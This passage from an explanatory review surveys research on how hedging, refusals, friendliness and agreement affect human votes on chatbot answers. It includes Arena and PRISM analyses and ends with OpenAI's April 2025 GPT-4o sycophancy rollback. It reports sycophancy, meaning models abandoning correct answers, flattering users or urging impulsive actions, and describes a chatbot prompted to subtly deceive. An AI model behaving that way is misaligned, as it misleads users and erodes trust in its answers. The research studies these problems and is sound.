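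*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) let participants check what they read, as they can in ordinary life. Its 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any sources they liked. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", with links to sources. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot with minor edits, and chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

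One group saw plain answers that opened with "Yes" or "No". In two other groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge instead. The hedge was first-person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The rest of each answer stayed the same. A fourth group saw no AI answers.

First-person hedges reduced the share of participants' answers that agreed with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. Even with hedged answers, participants did no better than people without the AI, who were right 74.2% of the time. However, this AI was wrong half the time.

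An exploratory analysis separates the questions by whether the AI was right. The table gives the share of participants' final answers that were correct.

| Group and type of answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
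| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. Whether hedging helps overall depends on how often the hedged answers are wrong. If that share is w, accuracy improves when

8.4 × w > 3.0 × (1 − w)

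which requires w to be above about 26%. For impersonal hedges, the gain was 15.2 points and the loss 11.7, so w has to be above about 43%. Half of the AI's answers in the experiment were wrong, which is why even randomly assigned hedges helped. If the effects stayed the same for a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, a first-person hedge on every answer would lower its users' accuracy by about 2.4 points. The estimates are imprecise, but they illustrate why hedges are useful mainly when they appear on the answers that are likely to be wrong.

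Hedges have other drawbacks. Participants in the first-person group did their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers, compared with 23.0% of plain ones, and these searches bring little benefit when the AI is right. Impersonal hedges increased the average time per question from 1.84 to 2.23 minutes. Both kinds of hedge also made participants less confident in their own final answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a similar pattern for displayed uncertainty information, which is a different treatment from tone. Participants' average confidence in themselves was 4.25 without the display and 3.96 with one version of it, while their confidence in the AI differed less, at 3.58 and 3.44.

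Seeing first-person hedges in some answers may have made people warier of the AI in general. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. The group that saw impersonal hedges showed no such difference.

How much a hedge changes reliance also depends on what other information the reader has. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". That range is far larger than the one Kim and colleagues found. But the task was a simulated trivia game without real chatbot answers, as Steyvers and colleagues point out, so participants had little besides the phrase to guide them. Kim and colleagues' participants had a full answer with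 links and could use the rest of the internet.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that the effect of hedging depends on when the hedges appear. Its 210 participants read the history of a puzzle task and judged a worker's response to an instruction to place a piece. They accepted 78.3% of wrong moves when the worker's message was generic, 57.1% when it described the move and 36.4% when it was hedged. People who could see the board accepted 30.1%. Hedged messages also helped participants tell right moves from wrong ones. In an additional condition, the hedge appeared only when the model's own uncertainty passed a threshold. Participants then accepted 50.2% of wrong moves and did not show the same improvement in telling right from wrong. A developer cannot know in advance which answers are wrong, so this condition is probably closer to what a real chatbot could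 achieve.

### Preferring one version

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges improved users' accuracy the most but also made them less willing to use the system. On average, participants rated their willingness to use it at 3.25 out of 5 without hedges, 2.91 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. One person in the first-person group complained that the system was "very non-committal in its answers". Ratings of how able, well-meaning and honest the system seemed hardly differed between the groups. Developers who chose between the three versions by asking people which one they wanted to use would have ranked the first-person version last.

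The two kinds of hedge may have had different effects because participants explained them differently. Among those who saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure", 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear". The impersonal group was more likely to blame conflicting sources or a hard question (51.5%, against 41.3%).

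People who dislike hedges do not necessarily like emphatic wording. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2025), 156 people played the word game Codenames with advice from a language model. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a paper on what people want from personal AI agents, reports that plainly worded advice satisfied them more than hedged or emphatic advice. Similarly, Hosking and colleagues found that caution lowered ratings more than assertiveness raised them. If the same pattern holds for the nitrate answer, deleting "probably" would make it more popular, but adding "definitely" would not help and might put readers off.

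Kim and colleagues and Xu and colleagues showed each person only one version of an answer, whereas a leaderboard shows two side by side. Someone who sees the neutral and hedged nitrate answers together can tell that they agree, and may choose the neutral one because it is easier to use. If the two answers disagree, the person may take the hedge as a reason to choose the other answer, or as a sign of honesty. Satisfaction ratings for single answers can't be used to predict which reaction is more common.

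## Which tone features predict votes at equal length

Votes on pairs of real answers can show which of these reactions is more common, as long as the analysis adjusts for length. Real answers also vary more than matched rewrites. A chatbot that avoids committing itself can do so in at least four ways, and people may react differently to each. Here are invented answers to someone who asks whether solar panels are worth buying:

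| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Hedged | They'll probably pay for themselves within ten years. |
| Cautious | They'll pay for themselves within ten years, but have a professional check your roof first. |
| Neutral | Supporters point to lower bills, while critics point to the cost of installation. |
| Refusal | I'm not able to give financial advice. |

A cautious answer adds a warning but states its claim without expressing doubt, unlike a hedged answer. A neutral answer gives both sides without choosing one. Studies of votes often combine two or more of these tones in a single measure, which makes their results look more contradictory than they are.

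### Admitting limits, friendliness and authority on Arena

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, analysed 5,240 votes from Chatbot Arena, all from one-turn conversations in which the voter had picked a winner. They sorted the conversations into 11 groups by type of request, such as code, advice or unsafe requests. They also defined 29 properties of an answer, including friendliness, an authoritative tone, length and clear formatting. GPT-4-Turbo rated most of these from 0 to 3. Four of the researchers checked 50 pairs of answers and agreed with 93% of the ratings for general properties such as tone.

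For each property i, φᵢ is +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The probability that the voter chooses A is

P(A wins) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)

The model estimates all 29 weights together, so the weight for friendliness applies to two answers that match on length, formatting, errors and every other listed property. Li and colleagues convert each weight into a "degree of preference", σ(α), the probability that an answer wins if it is ahead on that property alone. A value below 50% means voters dislike the property. The weights add on the log-odds scale, so an answer that is ahead on two properties with a degree of preference of 60% each would win 69% of the time.

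The model is Bayesian because it starts, before any votes are counted, from the assumption that each weight is probably close to zero. Li and colleagues chose a starting distribution under which half of all properties would have a degree of preference between 48.3% and 51.7%. The votes then move the estimates away from 50%. Most groups had only 400 votes, so the estimate for a property that seldom differs between two answers stays near 50% whatever people think of that property.

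The control for length is coarse. The model treats two answers as different in length only if the shorter one has less than 70% of the longer one's word count. Answers of 100 and 75 words therefore count as equal, and a pair with 100 and 60 words gets the same value as a pair with 100 and 10. The weights of other properties may still include some of the effect of length.

Admitting limits was among the voters' three least preferred properties in 9 of the 11 groups. Li and colleagues also fitted the model to five overlapping selections of votes, such as votes on requests that express feelings, and admitting limits was in the bottom three in all five. The dislike was especially clear for unsafe requests and casual conversation. The property covers statements such as "I cannot do something" and admissions of mistakes. One-turn conversations contain few mistakes to admit, so the property probably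 captures mostly refusals and statements about what the chatbot can't do.

None of the 29 properties measures hedges such as "probably". The closest is authoritative tone, which means sounding confident and expert whether or not the answer is right. It was in the voters' top three for exam questions and for functional writing, which includes product descriptions and legal documents. It was never in the bottom three. People expect such documents to sound authoritative, so the result may not extend to ordinary advice.

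Friendliness ranked second in casual conversation but was in the bottom three for language tasks such as translation and summarising. Politeness, which Li and colleagues define as courtesy and respect rather than warmth, was in the bottom three in 6 of the 16 groups and selections, including casual conversation. The average answer scored 2.78 out of 3 for politeness, so few pairs can have differed much, which weakens this result.

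In the 388 conversations where the user stated an opinion, voters preferred support for that opinion over any other property, even if the opinion was wrong or unfair. Sycophancy experiments, which vary agreement deliberately, are a better test of whether agreement itself wins votes.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo judge which answer in each pair was better. Admitting limits was among its three least preferred qualities in only 4 of the 16 groups and selections. When users stated an opinion, it most preferred answers without severe errors. Across the 11 types of request, having fewer severe errors gave an answer a 76% chance of winning with GPT-4-Turbo and 63% with people. However, GPT-4-Turbo had also labelled the errors. If it missed a mistake when labelling, it probably missed the same mistake when judging, whereas people may have reacted to unlabelled errors.

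To test whether these preferences could change win rates, the researchers told four chatbots to show either the three most or three least preferred properties for each type of request. Two of the researchers compared the answers to 80 requests with GPT-4-Turbo's standard answers. The least preferred properties lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's win rate from about 24% to 4% and GPT-4-Turbo's from 50% to 35%. The most preferred properties raised no chatbot's win rate by more than 3.75 percentage points, or three requests out of 80. The instructions could also have changed the length and content of the answers, so this experiment doesn't isolate tone.

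### Hedging, opinions and refusals across datasets

Researchers who choose the properties in advance can overlook something that matters to voters. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead used a neural network to find how the answers in a pair typically differ. Their method has three steps:

1. An embedding model converts each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, then summarises the result as 32 features. On average, only about four of them are non-zero for a given pair.
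2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature has a large value and describes how the answers differ. A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't match its values.
3. A logistic regression predicts the vote from one feature, z, and the difference in word count, ℓ:

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Movva and colleagues report how much the predicted win rate changes, at equal length, when an answer has more of a feature than its rival instead of less. For example, a change of −14 points means a predicted win rate of 43% instead of 57%.

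The regression does not control for markdown or for which chatbot wrote the answer. On Arena, headings, lists and bold text were associated with a 19-point higher win rate, so the regression would wrongly attribute part of that difference to any tone that often accompanies lists. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might dominate the votes. Their results therefore mostly concern advice, opinions and creative writing, and are less informative about factual questions, where a hedge can warn the reader of a possible mistake.

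The table shows results from six of their seven datasets. HH-RLHF is a set of comparisons that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. In PRISM, people from many countries discussed their values and controversial topics with 21 chatbots. Community Alignment has similar conversations, but one model wrote all the answers. PKU-SafeRLHF is about safety, and the Reddit data use upvotes on comments instead of votes on chatbots.

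| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
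| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Presents the answer as depending on the person | +1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses hedging and tentative language | +3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |

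The feature behind the 14-point drop in HH-RLHF and the 10-point drop in PRISM combines uncertainty with deflection, so neither drop measures the effect of just adding "probably" to an answer. Raters who vote against the feature may simply want the question answered.

Only the PKU-SafeRLHF feature describes tentative wording in an answer that may otherwise be complete, and its effect was +3. Ten of that dataset's 16 features had larger effects, but only seven were statistically significant, so +3 is probably indistinguishable from zero. The dataset also contains many harmful requests, so it is a poor guide to hedging in everyday answers.

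PRISM's raters disliked definitive opinions, but they disliked refusals to give an opinion even more. Movva and colleagues conclude that these raters wanted the chatbot to engage with the topic in a balanced way. The raters favored neutral answers over other answers and disfavored refusals, although both avoid taking sides.

The contrast between PRISM and Reddit may come from the topics discussed as much as from the voters. A definitive answer about how to fix a leaking tap is useful in a way that a definitive opinion about abortion is not. The Community Alignment result for optimism also involves content, because the optimistic answers leave out social criticism that the others include.

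The 21-point drop for cautious framing on Arena is the strongest evidence in the table that refusals aren't the only thing voters dislike. GPT-5's description of the feature includes disclaimers, hypotheticals and attributing claims to other people. These can all occur in a complete answer, but disclaimers are also common in refusals. Each feature has its own regression, so the estimate for cautious framing could include part of the penalty for refusing. A regression with both features would show how much of the drop is due to refusals.

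### Unsafe requests and the relabelling experiment

Refusing had the largest effect of any feature that Movva and colleagues found on Arena. They read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that one chatbot had typically refused an unsafe request while the other had complied. Voters nearly always chose the one that complied. In HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, raters tended to prefer the refusal when a request was harmful. Arena's visitors presumably want a chatbot to fulfil the requests they write, whereas annotators for a safety dataset probably have safety in mind.

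Movva and colleagues then trained a small reward model on the Arena votes. It scored 8.9% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, where guessing would score 25%. When they reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained the model again, its safety score rose to 46.2%. Its scores on the other parts of the test stayed within the original margin of error. A fairly small set of votes about refusals therefore caused much of the model's preference for unsafe answers.

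In the Arena ranking, the same change gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 112 more points, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 66%, and moved 16 of the 30 chatbots by at least 50 points. Unlike length and markdown controls, relabelling replaces the voters' choice with the researchers' view of what voters should have chosen, which is sometimes debatable. For example, one of the requests with a strong refusal feature was for a dark comic interview with a plane crash survivor who hints at having eaten the other passengers.

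In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and answers. Partial answers, which gave general information but left out details that someone could act on, reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. People's actual reasons for asking made almost no difference. Partial answers also contain more information than refusals, so tone alone can't explain the improvement.

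### Ratings of answers to the same prompt

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, returned to the PRISM data with stricter controls. In PRISM, up to four chatbots answer a person's opening prompt, and the person rates each answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 such ratings from 1,396 people, using a regression of the form

rating = conversation + chatbot + position + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + error

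The conversation term absorbs everything the answers have in common, including the prompt and how generously the person rates. The chatbot term absorbs each chatbot's average popularity, including any effect of its habitual tone. The position term accounts for where the answer appeared on the screen. The 12 features include length and the number of lists, headings and bold lines, so each coefficient compares answers to the same prompt with length and markdown held constant.

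| Feature | How Chen and colleagues measured it | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Logarithm of the word count | 5.56 |
| Lists and headings | Number of list, heading and bold lines | 1.93 |
| Viewpoint markers | Phrases such as "on the other hand" and "some people believe" | 0.65 |
| Positive sentiment | Score from a rule-based program | 0.19 |
| Validation phrases | Phrases such as "great question" and "you are right" | 0.09 |
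| Caution markers | Phrases such as "consult a", "please note" and "risk" | 0.05 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | Phrases such as "I cannot provide" and "as an AI" | −2.14 |

The 95% interval for refusal language runs from about −2.5 to −1.7, and the interval for caution runs from about −0.3 to 0.4. Even at the bottom of its interval, the drop for cautious language would be only an eighth as large as the drop for refusal language. These figures are per standard deviation. When a phrase is rare, answers with and without it can be several standard deviations apart, so the drop for an outright refusal may be more than 2.14 points.

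Part of the refusal penalty may be for stock phrases. A chatbot can write "as an AI" and then answer the question in full, and the measure would still count the answer as a refusal. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM answers had an 8-point higher win rate when they didn't mention being an AI. The chatbots in PRISM date from late 2023, so the penalty may differ for newer chatbots that use fewer stock disclaimers.

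The phrase list for caution consists mostly of warnings and leaves out "probably" and "I think", so its near-zero coefficient doesn't estimate the effect of hedging. The list is also a crude measure of caution, because participants didn't perceive answers with more of these phrases as safer. This measurement error may have biased the coefficient towards zero. The same problem could affect positive sentiment and validation phrases, which are also measured by matching words.

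An average effect near zero can also hide opposite reactions. Chen and colleagues estimated how much each feature's effect varied between people and between conversations. The effect of positive sentiment varied little between people but about four times as much between conversations, so cheerful wording may suit some requests and not others. The effect of validation phrases hardly varied between people or conversations.

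People differed more in how they reacted to refusal language. The standard deviation between people was 3.43 points, larger than the average penalty of 2.14. If these reactions follow a normal distribution, about 27% of people would give higher ratings to answers with more refusal language. The penalty was 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial subjects than in those where people could discuss anything. This may be because some people accept that a chatbot shouldn't take a position on abortion but expect it to help with a recipe.

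Chen and colleagues also looked at later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same chatbot. The penalty for refusal language shrank to 0.81 points, and the effect of viewpoint markers fell to 0.01. The small reward for presenting several views therefore seems less dependable than the penalty for refusing.

Across these analyses, raters penalise a chatbot more consistently for declining to answer than for hedging. The main exception is harmful requests in safety datasets, where raters prefer a refusal. The estimated effect of tentative or careful wording ranges from a 21-point drop on Arena to almost none in PRISM and PKU-SafeRLHF, and most of the measures include something besides hedging. Still, Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges can make a chatbot less popular.

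### Why a tone wins votes in one dataset and loses them in another

Movva and colleagues' method finds different features in different datasets, which makes direct comparison difficult. So they chose 12 general features and had a language model mark which answer in a pair showed more of each, using 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. They again held length constant but not markdown.

Several effects changed sign between datasets. An informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations and emoji, strongly raised an answer's win rate on Arena but lowered it in PRISM, where it had a larger effect than any other feature. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that emphasised harm helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment.

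These differences may come from the subjects discussed rather than from different tastes among the groups of voters. Arena's visitors ask about whatever they like, while PRISM's organisers encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects, where a joke is more likely to offend. The same person might enjoy emoji in a birthday message and dislike them in an answer about religion. Li and colleagues' results for friendliness support this explanation, because they come from a single website and still vary with the task.

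The tone preferences a study can detect also depend on how its answers differ. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, to start a conversation guided by their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 chatbots, some of which engaged with a sensitive question while others declined, so the votes reveal a lot about refusals and neutrality. Community Alignment used one model to write four answers designed to express different values, and these differ mainly in content, such as whether they mention sustainability. If both answers in a pair are equally hedged or equally friendly, the vote can't show whether the rater cares about that quality.

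Even within Community Alignment, people disagreed about some features, though more about layout than tone. They disagreed most about whether an answer should use paragraphs or lists. Most preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Emphasizing emotions and empathy had almost no average effect, and people differed little in their reaction to it.

Developers often combine several of these datasets to train one reward model. The votes for an informal tone on Arena and against it in PRISM may partly cancel out, or the larger dataset may determine the result. The standard training method assumes that all votes reflect one shared preference, so it doesn't represent the disagreement. A reward model could still learn that emoji suit some prompts better than others, but only if the prompts differ enough to show which group of voters a judgment came from.

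## Preference for answers that agree with the user

Agreement with the user is harder to measure than length because it depends on what the user believes, which many prompts only hint at. Researchers have to infer the belief, often with a language model, and then judge whether the answer agrees with it.

Agreement is also hard to vary on its own. A researcher can lengthen an answer without changing its claims, but changing "you're right" to "you're wrong" replaces the main claim and usually the reasons for it. Often one of the two versions is false. Li and colleagues found that voters favoured answers that supported their stated opinions, but this may be partly because many of those opinions were sound. Sycophancy is narrower than agreement, since it means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice.

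### Matching the user's beliefs in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters favored answers that agreed with the user, using 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 judged each pair on 24 questions, such as which answer was more truthful, friendlier or more empathetic. Two asked which answer better matched the preferences, biases and beliefs that the user had stated or implied. They then predicted the raters' votes from GPT-4's judgments, with the kind of regression that Li and colleagues later used.

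Being ahead on a single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, even when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or hid one of the other features, though an authoritative, assertive style predicted votes better in some of these checks. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances.

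An effect of 6 points is about as large as the one LMSYS found for a standard deviation of length, although the units differ. The 6-point figure may be a slight underestimate, because this regression pulls each weight toward zero even more strongly than Li and colleagues' does.

None of the 24 questions directly measures an answer's length or its use of markdown. The closest to length are the questions about which answer is more concise and which is more thorough, and a long answer with no wasted words could count as both. If longer answers tend to acknowledge more of what the user said, the estimate for agreement includes some of the reward for length.

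The word "preferences" is also a problem because it covers needs and tastes that a good answer should take into account. Suppose someone mentions being vegetarian and asks for dinner ideas. An answer with lentil recipes matches that person's stated preferences better than one with beef recipes, and a rater who chooses it is rewarding usefulness rather than sycophancy. The regression has a separate term for relevance, which may absorb part of this effect but probably not all of it.

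### Persuasive agreement against a correction

Sharma and colleagues also tested agreement with beliefs that were false. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, using the probability that Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2 gave to each one being true. In each test prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. There were three kinds of answer:

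- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right."
- a correction that explained why the user was wrong
- a sycophantic answer that argued persuasively for the misconception.

To make the sycophantic answers convincing, the researchers told a chatbot to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. Much of that gap could come from length and the lack of explanation, because a bare correction is a single short sentence. The Claude 2 reward model usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

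Five crowdworkers also judged each pair of answers, choosing between an explained correction and a sycophantic answer without looking anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

The crowdworkers were not the users in the prompts and may not have shared the misconceptions. The experiment therefore measures whether people recognise a well-argued falsehood, not whether they like being told they are right. The hardest level is also a poor test of truthfulness because it includes debatable claims, such as that the keto diet is safe and effective for weight loss. The researchers acknowledge that some of the statements they classed as misconceptions may be true.

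Optimising a chatbot against this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy but not others. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave increasingly favourable feedback on work that users said they liked and more often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another chatbot, that chatbot repeated fewer such mistakes and deferred less to wrong answers that users suggested.

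### Facts, opinions, praise and emotional validation

These mixed results are easier to understand if agreement is not a single behaviour. A chatbot could go along with someone who plans to open a bakery in at least four ways:

| Kind of agreement | Example | A test of whether it is warranted |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | "Yes, most new bakeries make a profit in their first year." | Check the claim |
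| Opinions | "You're right, a shop is better than a market stall." | Argue for the stall and see whether the chatbot agrees again |
| Praise | "This is an outstanding business plan." | Present the same plan as someone else's |
| Emotional validation | "Of course you feel that your partner is holding you back." | Tell the story from the partner's side |

The last kind has received less attention. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) criticises earlier classifications, including the common distinction between factual and opinion sycophancy, for leaving out emotional alignment. Validation can even contradict what the user says, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot reassures them that they did what was right for them.

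Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured several kinds of agreement in one language model, GPT-5.4-mini. They compared its default behaviour with its behaviour under three sets of instructions: to put accuracy before agreement ("objective"), to be supportive but free to disagree gently ("soft"), and to agree even at the expense of accuracy ("hard").

| Measure | Objective | Default | Soft | Hard |
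|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after repeated challenges from a user who is wrong | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Validates the user | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| More positive about work the user likes (ties excluded) | 65.2% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 90.4% |

The soft and hard sycophantic versions validated users equally often but differed greatly in how often they abandoned correct answers. The default version was at least as generous as either of them with work the user liked. Results for one kind of agreement therefore can't be used to predict the others.

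These behaviours are also difficult to identify from the text alone, which is usually all that researchers have when they analyse preference votes. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three hypothesised modes of sycophancy. A classifier given only the text identified the mode correctly 57.8% of the time, although the modes were perfectly separable in the language model's internal activity.

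Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research of this kind labels answers as sycophantic without checking how people perceive them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) uses a questionnaire to measure those perceptions. One of its three facets, excitement, is associated with positive perceptions of the chatbot, while another, obsequiousness, is not. Raters may therefore reward enthusiasm but not obsequiousness. Crude measures of praise could miss this difference, which may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found almost no reward for phrases such as "great question".

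### Experiments with people who have a stake

In most preference datasets, it is unclear how much the rater cares about being right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied disputes between people, where being told you were wrong is unpleasant. Their preprint reported two experiments, and the version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third, for a total of 2,405 participants.

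Two of the experiments used short stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had ruled against each writer, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants imagined being the writer and read either GPT-4o's approving reply or a disapproving one, which GPT-4o had produced by rewriting the forum's argument in its usual style. The first of these experiments also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it.

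In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight rounds of live chat. Hidden instructions told GPT-4o to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table shows the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

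| Outcome | Stories, varying warmth | Stories, varying source | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

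The approving replies changed participants' judgment of themselves more than their opinion of the chatbot. They also affected what participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read approving replies, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read disapproving ones.

Warmth had no significant effect on quality ratings or on willingness to use the chatbot again, so a friendly tone alone doesn't seem to explain why approving answers get higher ratings. The only significant effect involving warmth was its interaction with approval on moral trust.

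The study compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one and had no neutral condition. Participants may have rewarded the approving chatbot or punished the disapproving one, and the results would look the same. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found that people often saw approval in replies meant to be neutral, which makes a neutral condition difficult to design.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking a side. Both had the same instructions about tone and formatting, and a second step removed any remaining validating language from the neutral chatbot's answers. That step may also have made those answers shorter, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of agreement from that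 of length.

In one of their experiments, 500 people described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with each of three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. The chatbots were unlabeled, as on Arena. When asked which one they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. The published test statistic implies that the other two received about 25% and 20%. If removing one option leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged, people would choose the sycophantic chatbot over either of the others roughly 70% of the time. That is a much larger advantage than any single feature had in Sharma and colleagues' regression, but these chatbots were designed to differ sharply, and the participants were discussing their own lives.

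People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and recognising the user's strengths, while the scores for practical information hardly differed. Emotional validation therefore seems to explain more of the preference than any belief that the advice was better.

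Part of the behavioural effect that Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* may have come from the disapproving chatbot persuading people to apologise. In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not increase blame of the other person or reduce perspective-taking, compared with the neutral chatbot. However, these outcomes are different from willingness to apologise.

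Naveed and Fain tested whether people rate a chatbot more highly when it agrees with them more than it does by default. In one of their studies, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini (the default, an objective version and two sycophantic versions). On five-point scales, the objective version scored 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the default.

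The reward for agreement may therefore level off, or the default's average satisfaction rating, 4.41 out of 5, may already have been too close to the top of the scale to rise much. The study also had only about 50 people per version, which may have been too few to detect a small advantage. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed warmth and tone along with agreement, so they can't say whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or the way it disagreed.

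### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because the new model agreed with users too much, even though users had liked it in tests. The company released the new version of GPT-4o over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

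OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". In its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it wrote that besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's second account, the update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published no comparison with and without the thumbs data, so how much that signal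 contributed is unknown.

The failure of the tests is better documented. Before release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The results were positive, as were most of the automated evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because the test users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

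Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment with 1,364 people suggests that users don't tire of mild sycophancy. Participants in the sycophantic group felt increasingly understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, and they kept rating their conversations as more helpful than the neutral group rated theirs. The GPT-4o update may have provoked complaints because it was more extreme, or because it reached hundreds of millions of people, including many who disliked a style that a small test group had accepted.

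Such behaviour could also come from sources other than training on people's votes. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 models from five families at different stages of training. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models, which have only learned to predict text, but present in every model with further training. That training includes imitating example answers as well as optimising for preferences.

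### When the user is right

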